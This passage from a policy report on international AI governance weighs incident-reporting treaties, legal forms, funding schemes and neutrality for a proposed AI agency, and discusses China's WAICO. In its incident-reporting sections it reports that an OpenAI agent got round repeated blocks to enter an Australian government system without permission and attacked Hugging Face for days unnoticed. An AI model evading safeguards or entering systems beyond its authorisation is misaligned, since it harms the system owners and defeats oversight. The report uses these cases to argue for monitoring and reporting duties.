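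### Are voluntary commitments enough?

OpenAI had no legal deadline for telling Australia about the Medicare breach, and it did so at least 29 days after its security team had documented the case, in a message to a tip-off address. It did worse with the German wiki incident. Nolan writes that the company confirmed it only after Reuters had reported it, although unnamed employees said they had known for weeks.

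Still, OpenAI deserves some credit. It found the Medicare breach by voluntarily searching billions of past agent runs. Services Australia had apparently noticed nothing in almost three months, so without the search Australia might never have found out. OpenAI also offered a briefing and supporting evidence, and PM&C describes its cooperation since then as constructive. If every disclosure leads to a fine or a prosecution, companies may search less thoroughly.

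Australia's plans carry some of that risk. The rapid review suggested a new criminal offence for a company that fails to take reasonable steps to prevent harmful conduct by its model. A company that promptly reported such conduct might then be supplying evidence against itself.

Aviation has a partial answer. Under ICAO's standards, the sole purpose of an accident investigation is to prevent further accidents, and investigators must not release certain records, such as witness statements, for other purposes unless an authority decides that disclosure matters more. An AI law could likewise treat early reports leniently and punish concealment severely. A purely voluntary system can't do this, because a company that doesn't report an incident breaks no rule.

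A legal duty to report does not guarantee prompt reporting either. Services Australia has to report serious data breaches to the national privacy regulator. An audit described in iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* found that 117 of the 165 reports the agency sent between the financial years 2018–19 and 2024–25, or 71%, came 50 days or more after it had learned of the breach, compared with about a month for OpenAI.

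A company also can't report an incident it hasn't noticed. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* reports that, according to people familiar with the investigation, OpenAI didn't notice its agent's days-long attack on Hugging Face until well after the threat was over. By then someone had already alerted the FBI.

The evidence against relying on companies' goodwill is strong, at least for incident reporting. It supports binding duties with deadlines, and someone to check that companies monitor their own AI agents. A national regulator could impose the duties and carry out the checks, so the evidence doesn't settle whether an international organisation should.

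### What would a standing organisation add?

Two treaties already oblige states to warn one another of dangers that may cross a border, and each relies on a permanent organisation. The International Health Regulations, which the members of the World Health Organization (WHO) revised in 2005, cover disease outbreaks and other health emergencies. States adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident five months after the Chernobyl reactor in Soviet Ukraine exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government admitted the accident only on 28 April, after workers at a Swedish power station had detected the fallout.

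| | International Health Regulations (2005) | Nuclear accident convention (1986) |
|---|---|---|
| Who must report | The state on whose territory the event occurs | The state with jurisdiction or control over the facility or activity |
| Who receives the report | WHO | States that the accident affects or may affect, and the IAEA |
| What triggers the duty | An event that may amount to an international health emergency | An actual or likely release of radioactive material that may cross a border and endanger another state |
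| Deadline | 48 hours to assess an urgent report, then 24 hours to notify | "Forthwith" |
| Contact points | A national office that WHO can reach at all times | National offices and one at the IAEA, all available continuously |

Neither text would suit AI unchanged. Under the health rule, the state where the event happens must report it. For the Medicare breach, that could well mean Australia, which knew nothing about it. The nuclear rule fits better because it places the duty on the government with authority over the operator, here the United States. The health rule has the better deadline, since the nuclear rule's "forthwith" leaves room for argument about what counts as prompt.

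If an AI agreement had combined the two, and OpenAI had told Washington on 12 August, by which time it had documented the breach, the warning would have reached Canberra by 15 August, allowing 48 hours for assessment and 24 for notification. It would also have gone to a duty officer instead of a tip-off mailbox, so the prime minister's office might have known the same day. That would have saved 35 of the 92 days.

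The agreement would not have prevented the break-in or shortened the time OpenAI took to find it, which was the longest delay of the three. That would require someone to monitor agents while they run. An outside body could demand such monitoring, but it would need some right to inspect a company's systems to confirm that the monitoring takes place.

Even the five-week gain depends on two conditions. Both treaties bind states, so the United States would need a law that requires OpenAI to inform the government. The agreement would also need a suitable trigger. Albanese called the direct implications of the Medicare breach minor, so a duty that begins only with serious harm to another country might never have applied. A better trigger would be the agent's behaviour, because it found a way round repeated blocks and entered a system without permission. PM&C takes this approach when it recommends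 reporting "misaligned behaviour" as well as cyber incidents.

A sceptic can reply that the treaty is the useful part. The nuclear convention lets one state notify another directly, and states can keep a list of telephone numbers without an agency. Governments also have cyber emergency teams that exchange warnings every day.

Part of the reply comes from what existing networks did in 2026. Australia and the United States both belong to the network of national AI institutes, but Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the Medicare breach no sooner than the prime minister's office. The network exists to compare testing methods, so this wasn't a failure on its part, but it does mean that no one had the job of passing the news on.

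A permanent staff can also ask questions without waiting for an official notice. On 31 December 2019, WHO picked up a public statement about pneumonia cases in the Chinese city of Wuhan, and it asked China for confirmation the next day. The regulations allow 24 hours for a first answer, but China's came on 3 January. WHO could not force a faster or fuller reply, and neither treaty sets a penalty for a late report, but WHO did have a recognised right to ask.

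In AI, such an office would be most useful for connecting cases. A German wiki's operators, a technology company and an Australian agency each had a separate problem with OpenAI's agents. Anyone who knew of two of these cases would have had reason to look for more and to warn other governments to search their records. A warning might not have helped Australia find the intrusion, since its cyber agency knew about the Hugging Face case in July and still missed it.

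These tasks justify a standing staff with round-the-clock contact points and the authority to question governments. States could give the work to a small unit in an existing UN body, so the tasks alone don't justify a new organisation on the scale of the IAEA.

### One body or several?

Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp drew on the history of other international regimes to set out the main considerations in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020). They found two advantages in a central body. It has more political power, because other organisations have to take account of its rules. It is also more efficient and easier to take part in, since each extra forum adds meetings and reports, and poor countries can't staff them all.

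Cihon, Maas and Kemp counter that a central body could be slow and brittle. Large organisations take a long time to reach agreement. The first round of talks under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, in 1947, lasted less than a year, while the Uruguay Round, with more than 120 countries, ran from 1986 to 1994. If a single central body fails, or falls under the influence of those it should oversee, no other body is ready to replace it. They also describe a dilemma between breadth and depth, because strict rules deter states from joining and a body that seeks to include every state has to soften its rules.

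Forum shopping, in which a government or company takes an issue to whichever organisation suits it best, is a further consideration that depends on how states design the body. Rich countries did this when they moved intellectual property into trade negotiations in the 1980s. But campaigners against landmines also gained from a change of forum, winning the 1997 ban outside the UN talks that had failed to produce one.

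The other argument for a single agency is that it could coordinate policies. The treaty that protects the ozone layer encouraged industry to adopt substitute gases, some of which turned out to be potent greenhouse gases. Its members did not agree to phase these down until 2016. A single body might have caught the conflict with climate policy earlier, though separate bodies can also learn to work together.

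Cihon, Maas and Kemp concluded that a well-designed central body for a coherent set of issues could be worthwhile, but that locking in a bad design might be worse than leaving governance scattered across institutions. They expected it to stay scattered for the time being, and advised monitoring whether the institutions organised themselves. Six years later, they have done so only in part. The UN's new bodies and the national institutes have divided up some of the work, but none of them handles incident reports.

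On these criteria, the answer varies by task. Sending all incident reports to one place helps a great deal, because someone who sees only a third of them may miss the pattern. The dilemma between breadth and depth is also fairly mild here, since a duty to send a warning is a light burden on a government. Limits on autonomous weapons are different because military powers would resist them. If one agency handled both tasks, a dispute over weapons could also delay incident reports.

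In *Global AI Governance and the United Nations*, Ryan Nabil argues against a single agency. He points out that autonomous weapons are a problem of arms control, facial recognition one of human rights, and poor countries' lack of AI capacity one of development, and that each field has its own institutions and disputes. He proposes that expert working groups identify where the UN has an advantage and that existing bodies act there, such as the International Telecommunication Union on technical standards. He also wants the UN to concentrate on voluntary frameworks and non-military uses, and to provide information to developing countries.

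Nabil's main evidence is that countries struggle to agree even on a narrow subject. When the UN voted in 2023 on its first resolution on autonomous weapons, which was not even binding, five countries opposed it, including India and Russia, and eight more abstained, including China. He reasons that an agency for AI risks in general would do worse, since governments at least agree on what nuclear proliferation is and that it is bad.

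Nabil's argument is persuasive against an agency with the wide remit that Marcus and Reuel described, but less so against a narrow one. If an AI agent strays into a foreign government's server, the problem is not mainly one of arms control, human rights or development, so it isn't obvious who would receive the report under Nabil's scheme. He objects to an agency "without a specific mandate", and he accepts that some problems may eventually need new institutions.

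One of Nabil's arguments against an IAEA-like body has also weakened over time. He holds that AI has far lower barriers to entry than nuclear technology and many more private players, so inspectors would be out of place. That is still true of AI in general, but a few companies in two countries dominate the frontier. Nabil notes elsewhere in the essay that a handful of countries and firms hold most of the leading capability.

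*Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the report of the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI, took a position between these. It found existing arrangements badly lopsided, with seven countries belonging to all seven major international initiatives on AI governance outside the UN and 118 belonging to none. That supports the point about participation. Yet the report recommended lighter measures: the scientific panel and the dialogue, an exchange for technical standards, a network for building skills, a global fund, a framework for data, and a small AI office in the UN Secretariat to coordinate the work.

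The Advisory Body chose not to recommend an agency because it preferred a flexible, networked approach while the technology and its risks were changing fast, and because it wanted to build on efforts already under way. It did not rule an agency out, writing that states might need a stronger institution that could monitor, verify and enforce if the risks became more serious and more concentrated.

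That condition now looks closer to being met than it did in 2024. Frontier AI is concentrated, and AI agents have broken into real systems in ways that their developer did not intend and sometimes did not notice. The known damage has been small, so the seriousness of these incidents is still open to dispute. Wendy Hall, a former member of the Advisory Body, has since joined Simon Chesterman in calling for a blueprint for an agency.

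### The free-speech objection

In a commentary, the libertarian Reason Foundation opposes the agency because of the work on misinformation that Marcus and Reuel proposed for it. Even if the agency punished no one itself, Reason argues, a president or prime minister who wanted to silence a critic could cite the agency's experts as a neutral authority on what is false. Reason likens the plan to the Disinformation Governance Board, which the Biden administration proposed and soon disbanded.

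This is a good objection to that part of the proposal. Experts often disagree about what is false, and some governments already punish people for saying true things. A global agency would also have to write common standards with states whose ideas about speech are incompatible. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require services to uphold "core socialist values", while the US constitution would forbid an equivalent American law. A definition of misinformation that both governments accepted would probably be either meaningless or a threat to free speech.

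The objection is much weaker against an agency that doesn't judge content. Such an agency can record that an AI agent entered a server without permission, and the date its developer found out, without ruling on anyone's opinions. The commentary itself contrasts the IAAI with the IAEA and ICAO, whose goals it calls more finite and measurable, and collecting incident reports is closer to those goals.

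Reason also warns that governments could use such an organisation to monitor everyone who uses AI and punish unapproved uses. That would require powers over individual users, which an agency would not need to collect reports from a few developers.

Founders could write this limit into the statute by confining the agency to the behaviour and security of AI systems and barring it from assessing the truth of what people publish. Members would have to defend the limit later, because "safety" can be interpreted broadly. A government might ask for tests of whether a model spreads "harmful" political views and call them safety evaluations. Members could make that harder by requiring a formal amendment for any new task and by publishing every test the agency adopts. The limit would rule out one of the three examples Marcus and Reuel used to explain their agency in 2023.

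## What "non-profit" would mean: legal form and money

Founders can write limits into an agency's statute, but its legal form determines who enforces them. Marcus and Reuel wanted a "non-profit" agency, which generally means one that may earn more than it spends but may not pay the surplus to owners or members. The IAEA meets this definition because it has no owners. A private foundation in Geneva or a charitable corporation in California also meets it. The IAEA's member states hold it to its Statute, whereas a Californian charity answers to the state's courts and attorney general.

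The non-profit label does not guarantee independence from business either, as Marcus implied when he complained about OpenAI. Since October 2025, OpenAI's non-profit foundation has controlled a company with outside shareholders, including Microsoft.

### Four legal forms

Four existing bodies illustrate most of the legal forms an international AI agency could take. The IAEA is a treaty organisation. ICANN, which coordinates internet domain names, is a private corporation in California. Gavi, which funds vaccines for poorer countries, is a public-private foundation in Switzerland. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which helps victims of war, is a private Swiss association with special tasks under treaties.

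| | IAEA | ICANN | Gavi | ICRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can create such a body | States | Anyone who files the papers | Governments, charities and companies | Private citizens |
| Time to set up | Nine months from signature to entry into force, after almost three years of talks | Under four months from the US government's plan to incorporation | Launched in 2000, independent of UNICEF in 2009 | Founded in 1863, first treaty in 1864 |
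| Can it bind states? | Yes, if they join or sign an agreement with it | No | Only through grant agreements | No, but treaties oblige states to admit it to prisoner-of-war camps |
| Are its files and staff immune from national courts? | Yes, where states have accepted its immunities | No | Yes, in Switzerland | Yes, in Switzerland and other states that have agreed |
| Can it take company money? | Yes, under rules its members approve | Yes, almost all its income | Yes | Yes, but it refuses arms makers |

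A treaty organisation is slow to found because governments must first agree on a text and then ratify it. The IAEA's Statute, in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026*, required 18 ratifications, including at least three from among Canada, France, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States, so none of those five could block the agency's creation alone. An AI treaty that needed both American and Chinese ratification would let either country block it.

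A Preparatory Commission of 18 states was created the day the IAEA's Statute opened for signature. Before the Statute took effect, the commission could hire staff and borrow from the UN to cover its costs. An AI agency could likewise recruit people and draft its test methods before its treaty took effect.

The main attraction of a treaty organisation, apart from its power to bind states, is immunity. The IAEA's Statute provides for the privileges the Agency needs and leaves the details to separate agreements. Under the main agreement, national authorities may not seize or search the IAEA's files, and nobody can sue its staff over their official acts. The Statute also forbids staff to disclose industrial secrets. A developer that gave an AI agency details of an unrepaired security flaw would want the same assurances.

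Immunity can prevent people harmed by an international organisation from suing it. After UN peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti in 2010, victims sued the UN in New York, and American courts dismissed the case because the UN was immune. A company that lost customers because of the agency's faulty AI evaluation could face the same obstacle. The founders would need to provide another way to complain, such as an independent tribunal.

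A private corporation is much quicker to set up. The US government published its plan for ICANN in June 1998, and ICANN's founders incorporated it that September. But ICANN worked under a contract with the US Commerce Department until 2016, and American law still governs it. In 2020 its board blocked the sale of the registry behind .org addresses to a private equity firm, two weeks after California's attorney general had objected. Many charities with .org addresses were relieved, but an official of one American state had tried to influence a decision about a service used worldwide.

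An AI agency in California would face the same risk. In June 2026, an order cut off foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. A similar order could stop an American testing body's foreign staff from examining a model or sending their results abroad.

Gavi shows how a mixed group can start quickly and settle its legal form later. It launched in January 2000 with a $750 million pledge from the Gates Foundation, and UNICEF housed its staff. In 2009 it became fully independent, and Switzerland granted it immunities much like those of a treaty organisation. Its board, which includes governments and vaccine makers, cannot impose rules on countries. Gavi instead attaches conditions to its grants, which affect only countries that want the money. An AI foundation could attach conditions to grants of computing power or training, but the United States and China would not need the grants.

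The ICRC went further and acquired rights under treaties while remaining private. Five citizens of Geneva founded it in 1863, and states granted it a general right to visit prisoners of war in the Geneva Conventions of 1949. In 1999 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia upheld the ICRC's confidentiality by refusing to let prosecutors call one of its former interpreters as a witness. The judges accepted that warring parties might stop admitting the ICRC's delegates if those delegates could later testify against them.

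AI companies might be more willing to admit investigators on similar terms. But the public would learn less, because the ICRC normally takes its findings to the authorities concerned and publishes them only as a last resort.

A Swiss foundation like Gavi seems the closest fit for the coalition of states, scientists and companies that Chesterman and Hall proposed in 2026. The foundation could admit all three groups from the start and protect its files at its headquarters, but it could not oblige the United States to warn Australia about an AI agent that has broken into a government server. States would have to create that obligation by treaty, and the treaty could name the foundation as the recipient of such warnings.

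### A privately funded start

In *Philanthropy's Urgent Opportunity to Create the Interim International AI Institution* (2024), David Evan Harris and Anamitra Deb propose that charitable donors create an interim institution without waiting for governments. Harris, a former research manager at Meta, teaches at the University of California, Berkeley. Deb is a managing director at Omidyar Network, which backed the centre that Marcus and Reuel launched in 2023. Harris and Deb argue that foundations can decide faster than governments and can afford to back a project that may fail.

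One or more donors would give "tens of millions of dollars" for the first three years. The money would pay for 50 to 60 experts, including lawyers, social scientists and AI researchers, to work full time in one place, and for their travel and meetings. Harris and Deb thought the tasks might eventually belong in separate institutions, but that the experts would learn from one another if they started out together.

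The institution's first priority would be to help any government writing an AI law. It would offer technical and legal advice, translation and help with legislative strategy, and would try to make different countries' laws compatible. It would also build a prototype of a global licensing and registration system, so that a tested version would be ready when a country made licences compulsory. Other staff would develop tools to detect AI-driven propaganda and guidelines for testing models before release.

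Harris and Deb also wanted the institution to bring rival standards bodies together. Their example is watermarking, which means hiding a signal in AI-generated content so that software can recognise it later. The Chinese authorities and an industry coalition led by Adobe had each begun work on labelling such content, and the institution could try to connect them. It would also coordinate research on public problems such as climate change, and offer free courses.

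Harris and Deb call the body "interim" because they accept that it needs a democratic mandate in the long run. Within three years, its founders could place it and its assets under UN ownership. The staff would keep a record of their successes and failures to guide whatever came next.

The model for the handover is CNN founder Ted Turner's gift of $1 billion in 1997. Turner first meant to pay the dues that the United States was withholding from the UN. Instead, he set up a separate United Nations Foundation to support UN causes, and the UN created an office to oversee how it used the money. Harris and Deb suggest that the AI institution could pass to the UN through the same two bodies, if the UN's leaders approved.

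The budget looks too small for the list of tasks. Spread across 55 experts, $60 million comes to about $364,000 each per year, including travel and meetings. That is plausible for lawyers but low for researchers whom frontier companies also want to hire. Harris and Deb also ask for a global version of the National AI Research Resource, a planned American pool of computing power and data for researchers. The US task force that designed the American version estimated that it would cost $2.6 billion over six years. Harris and Deb would have AI companies reserve some capacity for outside researchers, but a private institution has no power to require that.

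Money is available for the smaller tasks, though less than Harris and Deb imply. They estimate that American foundations granted more than $300 million to AI programmes between 2018 and 2023, about a third of it, or roughly $17 million a year, for governance and policy. An institution that spent $30 million over three years would need well over half of that annual governance and policy funding, so it might take grants away from the civil-society groups it was meant to support. Their estimate is a rough minimum, though, and donors may well have become more generous since.

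The handover is a bigger difficulty. Member states would have to give the UN a mandate for the new tasks, which a donor cannot do, and find money for the staff after the gift ran out. Companies that had shared confidential material with a private institution might also object to that material passing to an organisation of governments, so the institution's first contracts would have to cover the transfer.

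The UN has filled part of the gap with its scientific panel and a digital office, so the case for philanthropy has shifted. The World Economic Forum's *The global AI dialogue must build infrastructure, not just consensus* recommends philanthropic funding for independent evaluation, technical training and coordination between sectors. A donor could pay for any of these without founding an agency.

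### What existing agencies cost

International bodies with demanding jobs can cost surprisingly little. *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (IAEA, 2025) sets the agency's regular budget for 2026 at €442.1 million. Verification, which includes nuclear inspections, takes €171.4 million of that, or 39%. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which inspects chemical plants and oversees the destruction of banned weapons, has €83 million a year, or about $91 million. ICANN expects $165.1 million for its ordinary operations in the year from July 2026. The UN's regular budget, which excludes peacekeeping, is $3.45 billion.

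Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported about $91 billion of capital spending in 2025, mostly on servers and data centres. That is about $250 million a day, so the IAEA's regular budget would have paid for roughly two days. Alphabet's servers also run Search and YouTube, so the figure overstates what it spends on frontier AI. But even in 2023, Sam Altman put the cost of training GPT-4 at more than $100 million, which is more than the OPCW now spends in a year.

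Governments or the industry could therefore afford an AI agency. It could not match the companies' salaries or computing power, so it would have to borrow staff and computers. Finding money that arrives on time and without conditions would be harder than finding enough of it.

### How payers gain influence

Most treaty organisations rely mainly on assessed contributions, the compulsory dues that members owe under an agreed scale. The UN scale is based on each country's share of world income, with reductions for poorer countries, a maximum of 22% and a minimum of 0.001%. The United States pays the maximum, followed by China at 20% and Japan at 6.9%.

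The IAEA adapts this scale. Its *Scale of Assessment of Member States’ Contributions towards the Regular Budget* (2025) raises the largest payer's base rate from 22% to 25%, leaves the rates of the 21 lowest payers unchanged, and multiplies everyone else's UN rate by 0.962 to bring the total to 100%. Many poorer members have also paid less than their full share of the cost of safeguards, and 32 mostly richer members make up the difference. The IAEA has been phasing out this discount since 2006. An AI agency could use a similar one to attract countries that have no frontier companies to inspect.

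Dues are supposed to limit a state's influence, because the state owes them whether or not it likes the agency's work, but a large payer can still delay payment. *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources*, a Korea Times column by the former Australian officials John Carlson and John Tilemann, puts the combined American and Chinese share of the IAEA's budget at 45% and calls the two countries' late payments "bullying behaviour". In June 2026 the IAEA had only enough money to operate until mid-August, according to the European Union's *Financial situation of the IAEA* (2026). More than half of its members had not yet paid.

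The IAEA's penalty for late payment is weak. A member loses its vote only when its arrears reach the amount it owed for the previous two years, and the General Conference can let a state that is unable to pay keep voting. A government can therefore withhold more than a year's dues and still vote on how the Agency spends its money.

Unpaid member contributions can threaten an agency's technical work. *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026) reports that the OPCW lacked a quarter of its annual budget in November, largely because the United States had not paid in full, and that it may have to pause the destruction of banned munitions in Syria. An AI agency in the same position might have to stop monitoring incident reports while AI agents continued to cause incidents.

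The United States is also behind on its payments to other bodies. By 31 August it had paid nothing that year to the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), while Japan had paid in full (FAO, 2026, *Regular Programme Contributions*). The United States paid the UN $725 million in mid-September (Reuters, 2026, *US pays $725 million to UN, easing its debt dispute*), but two weeks later it still owed $4.26 billion for the regular budget and peacekeeping (Legis1, 2026, *US Arrears to the UN Reach $4.26 Billion Amid Funding Cuts*).

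Part of that debt comes from a disagreement over the scale. The UN charges the United States 26.15% of the cost of peacekeeping, but Congress capped the American share at 25% in 1994, according to the Congressional Research Service. On a peacekeeping budget of $5.4 billion, the difference is about $62 million a year. Even if an AI agency's members voted for a scale, a national parliament could still refuse to pay its country's share.

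Donors have more direct influence when they earmark gifts for a particular purpose. The IAEA's total programme for 2026 comes to €758.9 million, far more than its regular budget. About €188 million of that, a quarter, was unfunded when the Agency published the plan and depends on voluntary contributions. Because members have kept the regular budget flat despite inflation, donors increasingly decide which of the projects it doesn't cover go ahead.

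A private donor can also shape an agency's work. In 2006 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, offered the IAEA $50 million from the investor Warren Buffett for a reserve of reactor fuel, on the condition that governments add $100 million. They did, and the reserve received its uranium in Kazakhstan in 2019. Many countries welcomed the project, but the idea and the funding deadline came from outside the IAEA. An AI company could shape an agency's work in the same way by offering to fund research on misuse by terrorists but not on the company's own security.

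An endowment is money that an organisation invests so that it can fund itself from the returns. Donors have most influence before they hand over the money, when they can set its purpose and perhaps choose the first board. Afterwards they cannot threaten to stop paying. Governments rarely tie up public money like this, so the donors would probably be rich individuals or foundations. Many technology founders would find it convenient to give shares in AI companies, but the agency would then gain when those companies' share prices rose, so it would have to sell the shares before testing anyone's models.

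A levy would charge AI developers. ICANN comes closest to this model, getting 98.1% of its operating income from the companies that manage and sell domain names, according to BTW Media. Those companies pay because they need ICANN's contracts to do business. AI developers would need nothing from an international agency unless governments required its approval for access to their markets.

States can also create a levy by treaty. The International Oil Pollution Compensation Funds, which pay for damage from tanker spills, collect contributions from companies that receive large amounts of oil by sea. Governments report how much oil each company received, and the Funds bill the companies. Governments could report each company's computing power or AI revenue in the same way.

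But a levy would give the agency an interest in the industry's growth. If it charged by computing power and then advised a slowdown, it would cut its own income. The founders could avoid this by fixing the total in advance and using computing power only to divide the bill among companies.

### A worked example

Suppose an AI agency spends $200 million a year, somewhat more than ICANN and less than half the IAEA's regular budget. The figures in this table are illustrative.

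| Scheme | Assumptions | Largest payer covers | Yearly loss if it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessed contributions | UN scale, with a maximum of 22% | $44 million (22%) | $44 million |
| Dues and earmarked gifts | $120 million in dues and $80 million in gifts; the largest payer owes 22% of the dues and gives half of the gifts | $66.4 million (33%) | $66.4 million |
| Endowment | $5 billion invested, with 4% spent each year; one donor gave 60% | $120 million (60%) | Nothing |
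| Levy on developers | Bills in proportion to computing power; the largest company has 30% | $60 million (30%) | $60 million |

If the largest payer left, the other members would have to raise their payments by 28% under the UN scale to cover its share. With the IAEA's base rate of 25%, the gap would be $50 million and the increase 33%. The remaining members would have some warning if the agency copied the IAEA's Statute, under which a departing state still owes its dues for that year. China would become the largest payer, which might worry some of the remaining governments more than the budget gap.

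A member that stopped paying could harm the agency more than one that left. Under the IAEA's rule, it could owe almost $88 million before losing its vote, and the other members could not easily redistribute its share while they waited for the money.

A departure does more damage when an agency depends on gifts, because gifts often pay for whole projects. In June 2025, the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., announced that the United States would stop contributing to Gavi, which relies on voluntary pledges. Other donors did not fill the gap, and at its pledging summit that month Gavi raised just over $9 billion of the $11.9 billion it wanted for five years.

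Of the four options, an endowment would best protect the agency if a contributor left, but it would be the hardest to raise. It would require $5 billion, five times Turner's gift to the UN. If the agency spent 4% of the endowment each year, a 20% fall in the value of its investments would cut the yearly budget from $200 million to $160 million.

The agency would depend more on the United States under the levy than under the UN scale, even though the levy appears independent of governments. If companies were billed in proportion to their computing power in the largest AI supercomputers, roughly 75% of which is American, a US withdrawal from the treaty could cost the agency about $150 million of its $200 million.

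Withdrawal is a realistic risk for a small organisation. The Center for Global Development calculates that the United States has left 22 of the 160 international organisations it reported funding in 2023. Those 22 received only 4% of that funding, so most were fairly small.

Founders could prepare for this by building up a reserve of at least $44 million, one year of the largest payer's dues. They could also lower the maximum share to 10%. The United States and China would then each pay $20 million, and the loss of either would be manageable, but the other members' combined dues would rise by 38%, from $116 million to $160 million.

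## What political neutrality would require

An agency with secure funding could still favour one government over another. Marcus and Reuel wanted theirs to be "neutral", a word that can refer to at least four different qualities:

- Non-alignment: the agency takes no side between rival states, such as the United States and China.
- Even-handedness: it applies the same test to every country and company.
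- Independence: those who pay for it cannot influence its findings.
- Value-neutrality: it takes no position where people's values differ, for example on how much danger is worth accepting for faster medical research.

The ICRC, the Red Cross body in Geneva, has some of these qualities but not others. It takes no side in a war and seeks to visit prisoners held by both sides. But it campaigned for the 1997 ban on landmines, which the United States, Russia and China have never joined, so it isn't value-neutral. Governments supply most of its money, so its independence depends partly on their restraint. A credit-rating agency can likewise judge every borrower by the same published method while being paid by those borrowers.

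### How organisations try to secure it

Founders often start with the location of the headquarters, because the host government controls visas and could put pressure on the staff. In 1988 the United States refused a visa to the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat, so the UN General Assembly moved from New York to Geneva to hear him. A host can also lose its reputation for neutrality. Switzerland adopted the European Union's sanctions on Russia in 2022, and Russia no longer accepts it as neutral. For an AI agency, the location of the computers would matter as much as that of the headquarters. If the agency were based in Geneva but tested models on servers in Virginia, an American order could cut off its access to them.

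Neutrality would also require rules for staff. Article 100 of the UN Charter forbids UN officials to seek or receive instructions from any government, and member states promise not to try to influence them. Article VII of the IAEA's Statute, in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026*, contains both commitments. An organisation can discipline employees who take instructions from a government, but it has little power over a government that tries to influence them.

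The United States and China, today's leading AI powers, have both tested the UN's rule. In 1953 President Truman ordered loyalty checks on Americans who worked for the UN. In 2018 Wu Hongbo, a Chinese diplomat who had run the UN's economic department, told Chinese state television that Chinese UN officials would defend their country's interests on matters of sovereignty and security. He said he had once had a Uyghur activist removed from a UN meeting.

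An AI agency would be especially exposed to political pressure because it would have to borrow experts from national institutes and companies. Experts who expect to return to a job in Washington or at Alibaba would know, without being told, which findings would be unwelcome there. The statute could let borrowed experts run tests but leave the final judgement to permanent staff.

The choice of director matters even more. At the IAEA, the Board appoints the Director General with the General Conference's approval, so a candidate needs support well beyond the leading nuclear states. But members can remove a director. In 2002 the United States led a campaign against José Bustani, the Brazilian head of the OPCW, the chemical weapons watchdog. Washington accused him of bad management, but he believed he had angered the US government by trying to bring Iraq into the chemical weapons treaty. Members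 dismissed him by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. An international labour tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful and awarded him damages, but did not reinstate him.

A single, longer term would free a director from seeking re-election. The statute could also allow dismissal only for stated misconduct that an independent panel has confirmed.

Geographic quotas limit any one bloc's dominance. Of the 22 elected seats on the IAEA's Board, five go to Latin America, four each to Western Europe and Africa, and three to Eastern Europe. Asia and the Middle East share four, and the last two go to members from groups of African and Asian regions. For staff, the Statute makes competence the main criterion and requires only "due regard" to wide geographic recruitment. Quotas balance national interests on a board but do not remove them, because each member still votes for its own government.

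Publishing its methods would help the agency stay even-handed, because outsiders could check whether it treated two models alike. But a developer that knows the test questions can train its model on them. The agency could publish its procedures, scoring rules and thresholds in advance and keep the questions secret. It could also give sealed copies of the questions to several governments, so it could later prove that it had not changed them for one company.

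Conflict-of-interest rules protect independence. The UN's scientific panel requires its members to disclose their ties, but an agency that judges particular models would also need to bar its evaluators from holding shares in AI companies. It might also make them wait a year or two after leaving before joining one. Such rules work best against financial conflicts and do little to stop evaluators from favoring their own countries.

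### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) describes WAICO as an "independent intergovernmental international organization", and *China launches Shanghai based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (Caixin Global, 2026) reports that it operates outside the UN system. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, has analysed the agreement's main articles, which the table summarises.

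| Feature | Terms |
|---|---|
| Membership | Open to all states, with the Council's approval |
| Seat | Shanghai |
| Organs | A Council, which takes decisions in sessions of all members, and a Secretariat |
| Votes | Consensus if possible, otherwise two-thirds of members present and voting; two-thirds of all members must attend |
| Tasks | Civilian AI only: building skills, matching supply with demand, aligning policies and technical standards, joint research and open-source work, support for the UN process |
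| Money | Dues on a scale based on the Universal Postal Union's; gifts from governments, companies and individuals if the Council approves; income from projects |
| Entry into force | After three ratifications |
| Withdrawal | At least one year's notice |

Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records eight more signatures on 30 and 31 July, including those of Iran, Vietnam and Georgia. China had reported 38 founding members by 9 November, when it announced that it was the first to ratify, according to 曹 and 孙's dispatch for the state news agency Xinhua, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (2026). The agreement then needed two more ratifications to take effect.

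*After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, from SESEC, a European standards project in China, lists WAICO's 37 members as of August. Sixteen are in Asia (counting Russia), 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. SESEC also repeats a Chinese estimate that the members have nearly half the world's population, but their populations add up to about 40% of the total.

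India's World notes that no Western or strongly Western-aligned country is among the founders. Not every member sides with China. Kenya, for example, also belongs to the network of national AI institutes with the United States and Britain. But the organisation is hardly non-aligned when China, one of the two rivals, proposed it, hosts it and describes it as its own achievement. President Xi Jinping called it "a major move by China" to answer the Global South, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

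The voting rules give China no special privileges, and it could not outvote a full Council on its own. If all 38 founders ratified, a session would need at least 26 members present. If only 26 came and they failed to reach consensus, a decision would need at most 18 votes. Magliveras worries about the period when WAICO may have only three members, since two could meet and one could carry a decision. That could happen only if the other abstained, because one vote out of two is not a two-thirds majority.

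China's influence as host is more likely to come from what it offers. BRICS Africa Channel's *2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference & High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance* (2026) reproduces a speech in which Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training programmes over five years. A government that wants some of those places has a reason not to upset China. According to SESEC, WAICO was still settling its leadership in August. The choice of its first chief executive will be an early sign of how much independence China will allow.

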